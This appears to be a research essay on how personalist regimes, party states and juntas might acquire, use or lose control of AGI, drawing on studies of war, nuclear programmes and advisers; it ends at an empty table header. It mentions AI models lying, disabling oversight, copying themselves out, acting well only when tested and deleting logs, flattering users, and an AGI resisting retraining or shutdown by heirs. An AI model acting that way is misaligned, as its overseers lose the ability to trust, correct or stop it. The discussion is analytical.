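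Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that AGI could make such changes avoidable. A government could preserve a detailed description of its goals almost perfectly by storing several copies and correcting any that differed from the majority. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an error at a given point before the next check, the chance that at least two are wrong there is about three in a million. The government could then have AGI systems interpret and pursue those goals, replacing any system that drifted with a fresh copy. Finnveden and his co-authors think those systems could pursue the same goals for millions of years if they could also defeat every challenger.

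*Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* compares using an AGI to interpret past leaders' wishes to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to decide what the American constitution means. Karimov's AGI could similarly have ruled on whether he would have wanted each prisoner released.

Most autocrats avoid naming an heir because he might gather supporters and take over early. With an AGI, a ruler could keep his choice secret and rely on the system to enforce it after his death. But insiders who now wait for an old ruler to die would have less reason to wait if the AGI would keep enforcing his orders afterward.

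The AGI's own goals might change. A person's values seem to depend on many habits and intuitions, which new experiences can alter. If an AGI's goals depended in the same way on the rest of its thinking, they might drift as it learned about the world. Restoring an old copy would undo the drift, but it could also erase what the system had learned since.

The heirs would also want to interfere. They would probably control the data centre and employ the specialists, so they could switch the AGI off or retrain it to obey them. The ruler could prevent this only by giving the AGI enough force to resist them. It could then enforce his will without him while he was still alive, and some rulers would surely find that too dangerous.

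The argument for very long survival also assumes that the system can defend itself against everyone, including foreign powers, which a middle-sized dictatorship could hardly guarantee. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asks what would happen if several such institutions had conflicting values. Those with rigid instructions might lose to those that could adapt. Preserved instructions therefore seem much more likely to last for decades in one country than for millions of years, though a few more decades of Karimov's policies would have mattered a great deal to Uzbeks.

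A leader's instructions are most likely to outlive him under personalist rule. A ruling party could more easily discard them, because it has committees that could choose his successor and order the AGI retrained. But a party has more reason to make its own rule permanent, and its members might want instructions that could never be changed, such as a rule that the party must always govern and that no leader may purge them. A junta changes its president often, so its officers would want an AGI that passed to each new president. They would be unlikely to accept orders from a dead colleague, but they might agree to preserve the army's privileges.

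### Russia

Vladimir Putin is 74 and has led Russia, as president or prime minister, since 1999. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) thought he might well survive the domestic backlash from his invasion of Ukraine, and so far he has. Frantz explains in Meduza's *a very grim portrait* (2023) that personalist rulers who have lasted 20 years are most likely to die in office, and that their regimes usually survive.

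Putin has used several of the methods Quinlivan describes. In 2016 he created a National Guard that reports directly to him, and put his former bodyguard Viktor Zolotov in charge. He also let Yevgeny Prigozhin build a private army, Wagner, which competed with the regular one. Prigozhin's march on Moscow in 2023 came after the defence ministry ordered his fighters to sign contracts with it. The rivalry produced a rebellion, as De Bruin's work would suggest, although the irregular force rebelled rather than the regular army.

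Russia's main AI models belong to Yandex, an internet company, and Sber, a majority state-owned bank. Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026) reports that a new law puts domestic models under state control. Putin could probably take over either company's system, since neither company has the backing of a party or an army.

Neither company is close to building an AGI, however. According to *消失的大国* (2026), a Chinese commentary on Russian AI, Russia's best supercomputers predate the tightening of sanctions and rely on old Nvidia chips, and the most powerful no longer ranks among the world's top hundred. BFM.ru's *Директор по развитию ИИ в «Яндексе»* (2026) reports that participants at a Russian security conference in September agreed that the country was behind the United States and China and that a lack of computing power would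 widen the gap.

The war has made matters worse. Ukrainian drones struck data centres run by both companies in October, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Kontur's *Russia’s AI industry fuels the war*, a Ukrainian study of 106 Russian AI companies, found that dependence on imported semiconductors remained a problem. Kontur wants tighter sanctions, but Putin has described similar limits. In a speech on 26 November, he named electricity shortages and complex components as bottlenecks in the technology race, according to Vesti.ru's *Путин обозначил барьеры для развития ИИ*.

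Russia would more likely adapt a Chinese open model than build its own AGI. Even a modest supply of chips might be enough to watch a few hundred insiders, so Putin could gain more control over his colleagues long before he could replace his army or police.

### Saudi Arabia's ruling family

A king with powerful brothers and cousins differs from Putin because his relatives can remove him without destroying their own position. In 1964 senior Saudi princes replaced King Saud with his brother Faisal, and the monarchy continued. Geddes and colleagues note that a ruling family seldom arrests or kills a monarch it replaces, so such a king also has less to fear from giving up power.

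The Saudi princes could once back such threats with force. Hertog (2011) argues in *Rentier militaries in the Gulf states* that oil money let the Gulf's ruling families build security forces with several centres of power and much duplication, which made their rule more resilient. The Saudi National Guard recruited from tribes that had supported the kingdom's founder, and according to Quinlivan, it occupied bases between the capital and the regular army. Different branches of the family controlled different forces. If one prince's ministry had acquired an AGI, the other princes would have had a reason to demand access and soldiers to back the demand.

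Mohammed bin Salman has removed much of that protection. As a new defence minister in 2015, he launched a war in Yemen without the approval of other senior princes. In 2017 he replaced his cousin as heir and then detained several princes, including the head of the National Guard. The family can still supply an alternative ruler, but its members no longer have separate armies to install one.

He also chairs HUMAIN, the kingdom's main AI company, which he launched in 2025. In *Tech-Patrimonialism*, an opinion essay on how leaders use technology to personalise power, Ebner (2026) writes that HUMAIN deploys urban security and AI crowd-control systems. These systems are far short of an AGI, and no Saudi model ranks among the world's leading ones.

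Saudi Arabia has plenty of money and energy, but its best chips come from American companies under export licences. That gives the American government some say over what HUMAIN, the kingdom's state-owned AI company, can build. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the company, so other princes who wanted to know how its systems were being used would have to ask him.

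## What do wars and nuclear programmes show about the three types?

Political scientists have studied whether rulers who, like Mohammed bin Salman, face little constraint from colleagues start more conflicts than other rulers, and whether they are more eager to get nuclear weapons. Starting a conflict and seeking nuclear weapons are both expensive and dangerous, and insiders may want to stop them, so past cases offer some evidence of how each type of regime would treat an AGI.

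### Machines, juntas, bosses and strongmen

The political scientist Jessica Weeks made the best-known comparison in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) and her book *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014). She argues that regime insiders can punish a leader for a foolish war, which many scholars had assumed only voters could do reliably. Insiders can do this if they can act together and their careers don't depend on the ruler's survival. Weeks calls such insiders a domestic audience, and she sorts autocracies into four types by whether the ruler faces one and whether the regime's leaders are civilians or soldiers.

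| | Insiders can punish the ruler | Nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian | Machine (the Soviet Union under Khrushchev) | Boss (Stalin, Saddam Hussein) |
| Military | Junta (Argentina 1976–1983) | Strongman (Idi Amin) |

A machine is a single-party regime whose leader answers to the party, while bosses and strongmen are personalist rulers. Party officials in a machine stand to lose from a failed war, and most have no particular belief in force. A junta's officers can also remove their leader, but Weeks argues that their training makes them see force as routine, distrust diplomacy and worry about the consequences of doing nothing. Bosses and strongmen face no domestic audience that can punish them. Many rose through violence, so they tend to be ambitious and to believe that force works, whether or not they were ever soldiers. Weeks therefore expected strongmen to be the most belligerent, with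 bosses close behind, then juntas, and machines well below the rest.

An audience could restrain a ruler by threatening to remove him if he loses a war. As an invented example, suppose that winning a war is worth 10 to him and losing it is worth −5. If he will stay in office either way, he gains on average from any war he has more than a one-in-three chance of winning. If defeat also brings an even chance of removal, which is worth another −20 to him, he needs more than a 60 per cent chance of winning.

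Weeks tested her argument on disputes from the second half of the twentieth century in which one state threatened or used military force against another. Each observation is a pair of countries in a single year, counted once in each direction, so that Iraq can start a dispute with Iran or Iran with Iraq. In simplified form, her model is

P(A starts a dispute with B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* + *b* + *cX*)))

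where *b* depends on A's regime type and *X* stands for other influences, such as the balance of power, alliances, trade and distance. The value of exp(*b*) is the number by which a regime type multiplies the odds of a dispute, compared with a baseline type. She also ran a version that compared each pair of countries only with itself over time, in case something peculiar to certain pairs explained the results.

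Machines were no more belligerent overall than democracies. Juntas, bosses and strongmen all started more disputes than machines, and strongmen started the most. Weeks also found that personalist rulers were more likely to stay in office after losing a war. Saddam lost Kuwait in 1991 and ruled for another twelve years, while Leopoldo Galtieri, the head of Argentina's junta, lost power within days of his army's surrender in the Falklands.

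### Are soldiers more warlike than lone rulers?

Other researchers think it matters more whether the rulers are soldiers than whether anyone can restrain them. Sechser (2004), in *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?*, found that states under military rule start significantly more militarised conflicts than states under civilian control, even though American officers often urge caution. Brian Lai and Dan Slater, who devised the four labels that Weeks uses, argue that military regimes lack a party to control society and the elite, so they start disputes abroad to rally support. Alexandre Debs and Hein Goemans point out that military rulers often face prison or death if they lose office, which makes them less willing to compromise with foreign rivals.

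Galtieri invaded the Falklands less than four months after taking power. To see whether such haste was typical, Siverson and Johnson (2016), in *Trigger-happy?*, measured how long new leaders took to start their first dispute. The table shows their results for disputes involving the use of force. A figure of 2 means that, at any given moment, leaders of that type who have not yet started such a dispute are twice as likely to start one as their counterparts outside the four types.

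| Type | Weeks's classification | Lai and Slater's classification |
|---|---|---|
| Junta | 2.24 | 1.73 |
| Strongman | 2.02 | 2.37 |
| Machine | 1.13 | 1.38 |
| Boss | 1.05 | 1.08 |

Only the two figures for strongmen and the figure for juntas under Weeks's classification are statistically significant. Civilian bosses, whom Weeks expected to be nearly as dangerous as strongmen, were no quicker to use force than anyone else. However, the two classifications largely disagree about which regimes are juntas. In the years that both cover, Weeks counts 105 junta leaders and Lai and Slater count 50, but only 16 leaders appear in both counts.

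Kim (2016), in *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?*, explains the juntas' record differently. A country with a hostile neighbour and a disputed border builds a large army, which is then well placed to take power. The border dispute may cause both the junta and the fighting. Kim found that juntas were two to three times as likely to emerge in countries with territorial rivals as in those with no rivals, while other kinds of rivalry made no clear difference. Once he accounted for territorial rivalries, juntas no longer started significantly more disputes than machines.

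Kim found that civilian personalist regimes were the most belligerent and monarchies the most peaceful. This contradicts Siverson and Johnson's finding about bosses, though the two studies measured different things. A boss could be slow to start his first dispute and still start many over a long career. Siverson and Johnson also adjusted for rivalry, though more crudely than Kim, and still found that regimes classified as military under every scheme were quicker to use force.

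The evidence that party machines are cautious is therefore stronger than the evidence for any ranking of the other three types. Juntas may well be more dangerous than machines, but on Kim's evidence the danger would come mainly from their border disputes. A junta with no territorial rival might be no more aggressive with an AGI than a politburo would be.

### Who wants the bomb?

Way and Weeks (2014) argue that personalist rulers have stronger reasons than other autocrats to want nuclear weapons and face fewer objections. For years, researchers comparing democracies with autocracies had found that regime type made little difference to whether a state sought these weapons. Way and Weeks argue that this comparison lumped together autocracies that behave quite differently.

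A personalist ruler may want a bomb partly because it could protect him from foreign attack without strengthening an army that might overthrow him. A nuclear programme gives the new military power to scientists, who can't seize power by force, though in Pakistan army officers guard the finished weapons. A bomb might also protect him from covert plots, since foreign governments would worry about who would get it if his regime collapsed. Way and Weeks think vanity matters as well, because many personalist rulers treat the state's achievements as proof of their own greatness.

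The people around a personalist ruler can do little about the cost of a nuclear programme or the risk that it will bring sanctions. North Korea spent heavily on its nuclear programme in the 1990s while large numbers of its people starved. Sanctions may even help a ruler by letting him blame foreigners for his country's problems, but Way and Weeks cite other research finding that sanctions destabilise personalist rulers more than other autocrats.

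Way and Weeks measured personalism up to 1999 with eight yes-or-no questions from Geddes's data. They include whether the leader personally controls the security forces, whether he chooses most of the politburo or its equivalent, whether that body is a rubber stamp, and whether dissenting officers have faced prison, exile or death. A regime counts as personalist if more than half the answers are yes. The score can change when the leader does, so Stalin and Mao count as personalist but Khrushchev does not. Xi Jinping might well qualify too, which would put China in a different category from the cautious machines in Weeks's research on war.

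*Making it Personal* (2012), a draft of the article covering 1946 to 2009, uses two lists of nuclear programmes because historians disagree about when some began and whether others count.

| | Singh and Way's list, updated | Jo and Gartzke's list |
|---|---|---|
| Share of years personalist regimes spent seeking the bomb | 7% | 5.4% |
| Share of years all other regimes spent seeking it | 2.1% | 2.7% |
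| Odds for personalist regimes relative to others, after adjustments | 4.95 times | 6.11 times |

Way and Weeks adjust for military and economic resources, the time a country has gone without a programme, and its number of neighbours, a proxy for how dangerous its surroundings are. They left past conflicts out of their main models because personalist rulers get into more conflicts, so adjusting for conflict would remove part of the effect they wanted to measure. Their result held when they included past conflicts as a check.

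These figures could still exaggerate how much personalist rulers want the bomb, because an incompetent programme adds more years to the count than a successful one. On the updated list, Libya sought a bomb from 1970 to 2003 without getting one. Way and Weeks therefore did a separate analysis of when programmes began. In one version of it, personalist regimes were about 2.5 times as likely as others to start a programme in any given year. If the yearly chance for other regimes were 0.3 per cent, about 6 per cent of them would start one within 20 years, compared with about 14 per cent of personalist regimes.

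This second result is less certain because it rests on 17 programme starts on one list and 15 on the other. But the link between personalism and the pursuit of nuclear weapons held when Way and Weeks left out North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya one at a time, so no single long programme explains it.

### How Iraq and Libya failed

Personalist rulers who wanted a bomb were not necessarily good at building one. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer studied two failed programmes using archives and interviews with people who had worked on them. She argues in *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (Good Authority, 2016) that a ruler who weakens the state to protect himself can easily launch a nuclear programme but lacks the institutions to run it or check its progress.

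Muammar Gaddafi had dismantled most of Libya's state institutions in the 1970s. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) describes expensive laboratory equipment that nobody could repair, and other equipment that stayed in its boxes because staff feared the unsteady electricity supply would ruin it. Sand clogged the pipes of the research reactor. Scientists worked on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, throughout the 1980s without success. Many staff didn't come to work, and the regime had so few scientists that it couldn't dismiss them. Egyptian employees went on strike during Libya's 1977 conflict with Egypt and apparently won better conditions.

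Saddam had a larger and more capable state, but he had split it into competing agencies. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, he became more determined to get a nuclear weapon. In 1985 his scientists promised him a breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be. They knew by 1987 that they would miss the deadline, but nobody wanted to tell him. When they could no longer hide the delay, they blamed an agency run by his son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, and Saddam then put Kamel in charge of them.

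Kamel threatened to imprison anyone who deliberately caused delays, though he never did. He also broke Saddam's rule against seeking help abroad and bought equipment from Germany and elsewhere. The programme began to make progress, and Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait in 1990. That autumn, Kamel falsely told Saddam that the programme was about to succeed.

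Iraq came close to building a bomb, which suggests that personalist rule hinders a nuclear programme but does not necessarily stop it. Stalin and Mao, both classed as personalist in Way and Weeks's data, succeeded in building one. Stalin dominated the Soviet state but kept its large bureaucracy working, while Gaddafi tried to do without one. A lone ruler's chances of building an AGI would therefore depend heavily on how much he had damaged the state while consolidating power.

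### How much is an AGI like a bomb?

A ruler might expect either a nuclear weapon or an AGI to keep him in power, and building either takes years of work by people whose progress he cannot easily judge. No study has tested whether the nuclear findings also apply to AGI.

A ruler can use an AGI at home every day, whereas a bomb is useful to him mainly as a threat to foreigners. Saddam and Gaddafi neglected their nuclear programmes when wars or domestic troubles seemed more urgent. A ruler would be much less likely to neglect an AGI that helped with those troubles. It might also pay for itself, so insiders would have less reason to complain about the cost.

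A politburo that would approve a nuclear programme might still resist an AGI under the leader's personal control, because he could use it against them. Insiders around a lone ruler would have less power to resist. The nuclear record suggests that a personalist ruler would face the least resistance to acquiring an AGI. It cannot show whether he would want one more than a general secretary would, since a general secretary could use it to escape his colleagues' control.

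The decision to acquire an AGI might also differ from the decision to build nuclear weapons. Leaders have to start a nuclear weapons programme, whereas companies are already developing advanced AI for profit. The nearest equivalent would be taking over a company's model or, in a poorer state, downloading an open one. Downloading a model would avoid many of the failures Gaddafi's engineers faced, though the state would still have to keep the chips running on an unreliable electricity supply.

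### Would a ruler use it abroad?

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so nuclear programmes provide more evidence about who wants such power than about who would use it. There is better evidence on nuclear latency, which means having the technology to make a bomb but not having made one. An AGI might be more like latency than a bomb, because it could help a state develop many weapons without being one itself.

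*When personalism matters* (2024), which covers 1945 to 2000, counted a state as having nuclear latency if it could enrich uranium or extract plutonium, at least in a laboratory. In a typical case, personalist regimes had a 9.9 per cent chance of pursuing latency, compared with 5.3 per cent for other regimes. States with latency were also about 40 per cent more likely than others to start a dispute with any given country, though the chance in a typical pair of countries was only about 1 in 5,000 a year.

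The study's main finding is that nuclear latency made personalist rulers more aggressive than other leaders. The study attributes this to latency making a ruler feel safer from retaliation, and to nobody around a personalist ruler being able to correct him if he is wrong. The effect on disputes was detectable only where the personalism score exceeded about 0.66 out of 1, and then only by a lenient statistical standard. The study is therefore modest evidence that an AGI would embolden a lone ruler more than a politburo.

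Together with Weeks's results, it suggests that a party machine would be the most cautious about using an AGI in an open military confrontation. But this caution depends on the insiders' power to punish the leader, which an AGI could weaken. In the earlier example, the leader needed a 60 per cent chance of winning to go to war because defeat brought a 50 per cent chance of removal. If an AGI cut that risk of removal to 10 per cent, he would need only a 41 per cent chance of winning. He might therefore become more willing to fight even if the AGI did not improve his army.

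These studies of military disputes provide almost no evidence about cyberattacks. A general secretary's colleagues would notice if he moved troops to a border, but they might never learn that he had ordered an AGI to break into a foreign power grid. Even if they found out, they might not object to an attack that seemed to take few resources and be easy to deny. Party machines' good record in open disputes may therefore not extend to secret AGI operations.

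### Would a ruler accept limits?

Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in late 2003 as part of a deal to improve relations with the United States and Britain. A personalist ruler has few colleagues who can object, which makes it easier to start a programme and may also make it easier to end one. But Gaddafi's programme had failed for three decades, and a ruler whose AGI detected plots against him and brought in money every day would be giving up much more.

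Rebels killed Gaddafi in 2011, after Western air forces had bombed his troops. An American-led invasion in 2003 overthrew Saddam, whose nuclear programme had ended after the 1991 Gulf War, and he was later hanged. A publication from the Wilson Center, an American research institute, argues that their fates may have given other autocrats a personal reason to keep their nuclear ambitions. A ruler would have similar grounds to distrust a promise to leave him in peace if he gave up his AGI.

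Saddam also had trouble proving that he had disarmed. Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheater's Dilemma* explains that from 1991 to 2003 Iraq's leaders had to decide how much to reveal about their past weapons work. Revealing more made other countries unlikely to lift sanctions, but continued denial kept the sanctions in place too. Saddam's subordinates made the problem worse because they had their own interests and did not always do what the leadership wanted. An AGI would be even harder to account for, since a ruler who deleted the model could hardly prove that no official had kept a copy.

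Inspection could also threaten a ruler's personal safety. In the late 1990s, United Nations inspectors looking for hidden weapons investigated the agencies that protected Saddam, which may explain much of his obstruction. A lone ruler who used an AGI to guard himself would have the same reason to keep inspectors away from its logs, even if he had nothing illegal to hide. He might more readily accept a limit on the number of chips he owned, because outsiders could verify that limit without learning how he protected himself.

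There is much less evidence on whether party states or juntas would accept limits. Argentina and Brazil agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear sites, but both had returned to civilian rule by then. A politburo could arguably make a more durable promise than a lone ruler, because the party would probably outlast its leader and could hold his successor to the agreement. But several powerful members might each have to approve the deal, and any of them might control an agency that wanted to keep its system.

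An AGI might also act in ways its owner did not intend, which would give every ruler a reason to accept limits for his own protection. Nuclear history offers little guidance on how strong that reason would be, because Saddam worried about foreign attack and his own officials but never had to consider whether a nuclear weapon might act on its own.

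## Which type is most likely to misjudge an AGI or lose control of it?

Few rulers could judge for themselves whether an AGI was safe to use, so they would need advisers able to find its faults and willing to report them. Personalist rulers seem especially likely to lack such advisers. Saddam Hussein's nuclear scientists, for example, hid their delays from him for as long as they could. But party states and juntas have also made terrible mistakes.

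### Why a ruler might prefer a mediocre adviser

*Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, explains part of the problem. It argues that dictators generally prefer loyal subordinates to competent ones, because a competent one is more likely to notice the leader's weaknesses and change sides. One of the economists summarised the argument in "Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent" (*The Moscow Times*, 2013).

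Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, make a version of this idea part of a larger model. A ruler doesn't know whether he is vulnerable to a challenger. He can pay for a precaution that keeps him safe, or save the money and lose power if he turns out to be vulnerable. His adviser gets a signal about the danger, which is correct with probability *θ*. If the signal shows danger, the adviser can report it and earn a wage *w*, or say that all is well and hope for a reward *R* from the challenger. If the ruler survives, he discovers the lie and imposes a punishment *π*. The adviser lies if

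*R* > *w* + (*w* + *π*) × (1 − *q*)(1 − *θ*)/(*q* × *θ*)

where *q* is the chance that the ruler is vulnerable. A very competent adviser who sees danger is almost certain that the ruler will fall, so he has little fear of punishment and will lie for a small reward.

The table compares two advisers when *q* is 0.3, *w* is 1 and *π* is 9. The rewards on offer follow an exponential distribution with an average of 2.

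| | Adviser who is right 99% of the time | Adviser who is right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest reward that tempts him to lie | 1.2 | 5.1 |
| Chance that he lies when he sees danger | 54% | 8% |
| Chance that the ruler falls | 16% | 6% |
| Chance of a needless precaution | 0.3% | 10% |

The ruler is much safer with the less able man, though he wastes money on a precaution about one time in ten. But if the same man had to judge an AGI, he would miss 15 per cent of the dangers even with no reason to lie. Egorov and Sonin think dictators make their worst blunders because their advisers fail to see or say that a plan will end in disaster, not because their advisers betray them.

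### How repression makes the advice worse

In the larger model, the winner of each power struggle decides whether to execute the loser. A ruler who has executed opponents can expect the same treatment if he falls, so he cares even more about loyalty and appoints less able people, whose worse advice makes a fatal mistake more likely. If everyone expects to be executed anyway, a new ruler gains nothing by showing mercy, and the executions continue. Rulers can also fall into a pattern of sparing the losers. Seventeen of Mexico's 54 leaders in the nineteenth century held office more than once, so losing power there was often survivable.

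The model also predicts that rulers caught in this pattern choose less competent advisers when repression works better. If an AGI stopped opponents from organising, such a ruler could therefore choose less competent people to supervise it.

Egorov and Sonin's main example is Russia. Vladimir Putin came to rely on old personal connections over professional officials, and gave high government posts to as many as seven former bodyguards. Before invading Ukraine in 2022, he ignored military and foreign policy experts unless they fully supported his decision. Egorov and Sonin call much of the evidence about how he reached that decision anecdotal. They also list blunders by other types of regime, including the Argentine junta's invasion of the Falklands, so their examples do not prove that lone rulers make more mistakes.

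Their theory does give one reason to expect better advice in a party state or a junta. If a ruler consults a council, its members have to coordinate to deceive him, so each is less tempted to try. He can therefore risk appointing abler people, and he can also combine what they know. This helps only if the members actually advise him. A council of former bodyguards would find it just as hard to coordinate a plot, but its members might all miss the same fault in an AGI.

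In Egorov and Sonin's model the challenger comes from outside, whereas Gehlbach considers a deputy who wants the ruler's job. An incompetent ruler who keeps no deputy because he fears being replaced by one might have nobody who can both understand a worrying test result and meet with him privately.

### Does personalist rule cost a country growth?

If personalist rulers get worse advice, their countries might grow more slowly. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) tested this on data from 1960 to 2010. On one common set of measures, incomes grew by an average of 2.4 per cent a year in democracies, 2.3 per cent in autocracies with strong institutions and 1.4 per cent in personalist ones. Over fifty years, an extra percentage point of growth each year makes a country about 64 per cent richer.

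Poor countries might be more likely to fall under personalist rule in the first place, and economic crises often come just before a change of regime. Blattman and his co-authors therefore estimated

income = *a* × autocracy + *p* × personalist rule + effects of the last four years' income + country effect + year effect

where income is the logarithm of GDP per person. The country effect allows for lasting differences between countries, and the year effect for events that hit all of them, such as an oil crisis. The number of interest is *p*, the difference between personalist and other autocracies.

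They ran seven main versions, using six measures of personalism. In three, personalist rule lowered income in the first year by a statistically significant amount. The loss was 1.0 and 1.1 per cent in the two versions that used Sumner and Gandhi's measure of how far a ruler has consolidated power, and 0.9 per cent in the one that counted the branches of government able to block a policy. The version that used the types defined by Geddes and her colleagues showed a loss of 0.6 per cent and the other three showed small gains, but all four of these results could be due to chance.

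The three significant results hardly changed when Blattman and colleagues removed one country at a time, dropped extreme years or allowed for how long the leader had been in office. The result for Geddes's types became larger, and usually significant, when they used other sources of income data. The main weakness is that the measures of personalism often disagree about which regimes are personalist, including Mao's China. Most of the correlations between the measures are only around 0.2.

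Autocracies with stronger institutions did not do significantly worse than democracies in any of the seven versions. But that group combines party states, juntas and monarchies, so the study can't show whether a politburo or a junta manages an economy better.

The possible causes of slower growth matter more to a demanding technical programme than the overall loss. Autocracies that were personalist by Sumner and Gandhi's measure had less private investment and lower productivity than other autocracies, and those that were personalist by the number of branches able to block policy had lower school enrolment. An AGI programme needs capital and educated people, so a personalist ruler would probably start at a disadvantage. He could still protect one favoured project from the wider economy's problems, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb. Slow growth is better evidence that he would have trouble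 building an AGI than that he would lose control of one, especially if he could download it.

Nyrup (2020), in *The Myth of the Benevolent Autocrat?*, used data on cabinet members to follow individual autocrats over time. He found that the economy did better under the same dictator when a strong ruling elite or an organised civil society constrained him. He also found that only constrained autocrats suffered politically after a severe recession. An unconstrained ruler may therefore learn less from his mistakes, and might keep using a faulty AGI after its first serious failure.

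### False reports inside a party state

A party leader with able colleagues can still be badly informed, because most of what they know comes from lower officials. In 2022, for example, officials in Henan gave red covid health codes to 1,317 bank depositors to keep them from protesting. A red code was supposed to mean a risk of infection, but these depositors wanted their money back after a corruption scandal. They complained publicly, and the authorities later punished five officials in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital.

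Accounts of the Henan case usually focus on repression, but it also involved false data. Anyone in Beijing who used the codes to track the epidemic would have counted healthy depositors as possible carriers. A more capable AI might have detected that the people with red codes all had accounts at the same few banks, but only if it had the banks' records and somebody had asked it to look.

Anastasopoulos and Lian explain that such errors keep occurring because local officials have reason to underreport unrest when leaders demand stability and to exaggerate threats when leaders demand vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems to the state may also overstate how reliable those systems are. During Mao's Great Leap Forward, from 1958 to 1962, local officials reported grain harvests far larger than the real ones, and the state based its share on the false totals. Nyrup cites estimates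 that between 20 and 45 million people died in the famine.

AGI testing could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a politburo wanted the system in service before the next party congress, and a worrying result had to pass through a laboratory director, a city official, a ministry and a party commission. If each had an 80 per cent chance of passing it on honestly, it would reach the politburo only 41 per cent of the time. A second, independent chain would raise that to 65 per cent. The party's habit of using several watchdogs could help, provided they didn't all depend on the same laboratory for their facts.

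### Would an AGI cure the ruler's ignorance?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has argued that AI could turn dictators' desire to concentrate information into an advantage. China's leaders already value surveillance data that local officials can't distort. Information from Tibet still passes through several layers of officials, but Weber thinks it might soon go straight to Beijing.

Farrell, Newman and Wallace take the opposite view in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022). In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), Farrell summarises their argument that officials manipulate any data that affects their careers, and that AI can't solve this because the problem is political. AI can also reinforce its own errors. If police search one district more often, they find more suspects there, and a system trained on the results sends them back. Farrell and his co-authors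 think such errors would be worse in autocracies, where fewer people can criticise them openly. Farrell later described these claims as plausible rather than proven.

The political scientist Eddie Yang found some evidence, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, that AI censors less accurately where there has been more repression, especially during a political crisis. Fearful people give the AI few examples to learn from, and when a crisis makes them speak out, it doesn't recognise what they are saying. According to Farrell, Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company had built to detect politically sensitive content.

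Adding more of the same data barely helped. To see why, suppose 30 per cent of users are angry with the government and one in ten of them says so online, so 3 per cent of users complain. If a crackdown doubles the number of angry users but halves the share of them who dare to speak, 3 per cent still complain. Collecting a billion more posts would give a more precise estimate of that 3 per cent, but it wouldn't show that anger had doubled.

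Posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which China's censors don't control, improved the AI's accuracy. *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, which Yang co-wrote, argues that open societies supply information useful to repressive AI. But Law points out that people on Chinese platforms use different slang and codes, so posts on foreign platforms are only a partial substitute.

Yang studied AI systems much weaker than an AGI. An AGI could also examine bank withdrawals, absences from work and the questions people ask their doctors, and it might infer a great deal from what people avoid saying. It would still have trouble inferring opinions that people had never acted on, and it could test its guesses properly only in a crisis.

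An AGI trained on censored data might also be excellent at everything except politics. Jennifer Pan of Stanford told Truex that Chinese models perform very well on most tasks, but that politics can interfere unexpectedly. While she was using the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to plan a visit to the Great Wall, it deleted the whole conversation, including the ticket information, when Mao Zedong came up. A ruler who saw an AGI solve hard engineering problems might reasonably but wrongly trust its reports on public opinion too.

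### An adviser with nothing to gain from lying

An AGI could still be a better adviser than any person the ruler could appoint. In Egorov and Sonin's model, ability is dangerous because a challenger can reward an able adviser for lying. An AGI might have no use for money or office. If it were right 99 per cent of the time and always honest, the ruler would no longer have to choose between loyalty and competence, and his chance of falling in the earlier example would be 0.3 per cent, compared with 6 per cent under the mediocre adviser.

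A challenger could still bribe the custodians who trained the AGI. The ruler would also have to be sure that it had no goals of its own that gave it a reason to deceive him.

Even without bribes or hidden goals, training could teach an AGI to flatter. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it praised and agreed with users too readily. The company admitted giving too much weight to users' immediate reactions. A company with hundreds of millions of users soon hears about such a mistake, but a ruler's private AGI might have only one important user, and its trainers would know that he disliked bad news.

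State propaganda can also affect a model even if nobody at the laboratory intends it. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that governments can shape a model's answers by controlling the media it learns from. Yang said in UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* that small changes in the training data systematically changed the answers to the same political question. An audit reported by Fortune (2026) put 6,051 prompts about 37 countries to four American models. The models tended to describe countries with less press freedom more favourably when prompted in the local language than in English.

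These answers favour governments, not necessarily the person asking. When a ruler asks, though, an answer that favours his government might also favour him. If his newspapers reported that the public loved him, an AGI trained on them might repeat the claim, and he could mistake his own propaganda for independent confirmation.

Rulers could test the AGI for flattery by checking its predictions against events, or by asking it the same question under another person's name. A politburo might do this more readily than a lone ruler, since its members disagree and each would want to know whether the AGI agreed with whoever was asking. But if they all wanted to hear that the party was popular, their disagreements would not reveal that the AGI was falsely telling them so.

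### Who could stop a dangerous AGI?

A ruler would lose control of an AGI if it pursued something he didn't intend and he could no longer correct it or switch it off. Weber lists this among the risks to the Chinese Communist Party, noting that some language models already lie, disable their oversight mechanisms or copy themselves to outside servers. He imagines a police robot that learns to ignore human orders because they make it less efficient, and asks what would happen if the system running a whole city did the same.

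Suppose an engineer discovered that an AGI behaved well whenever it detected a test and deleted some of its logs at other times. Somebody would have to report this, and somebody would have to delay the AGI's deployment or, if it was already in use, order a shutdown. No study has compared how autocracies would handle such a case, so the table is inferred from how each type treats bad news and dissent.

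| Regime | Who could report the result | Who could delay or stop the AGI | Likely cost to whoever spoke up |
|---|---|---|---|
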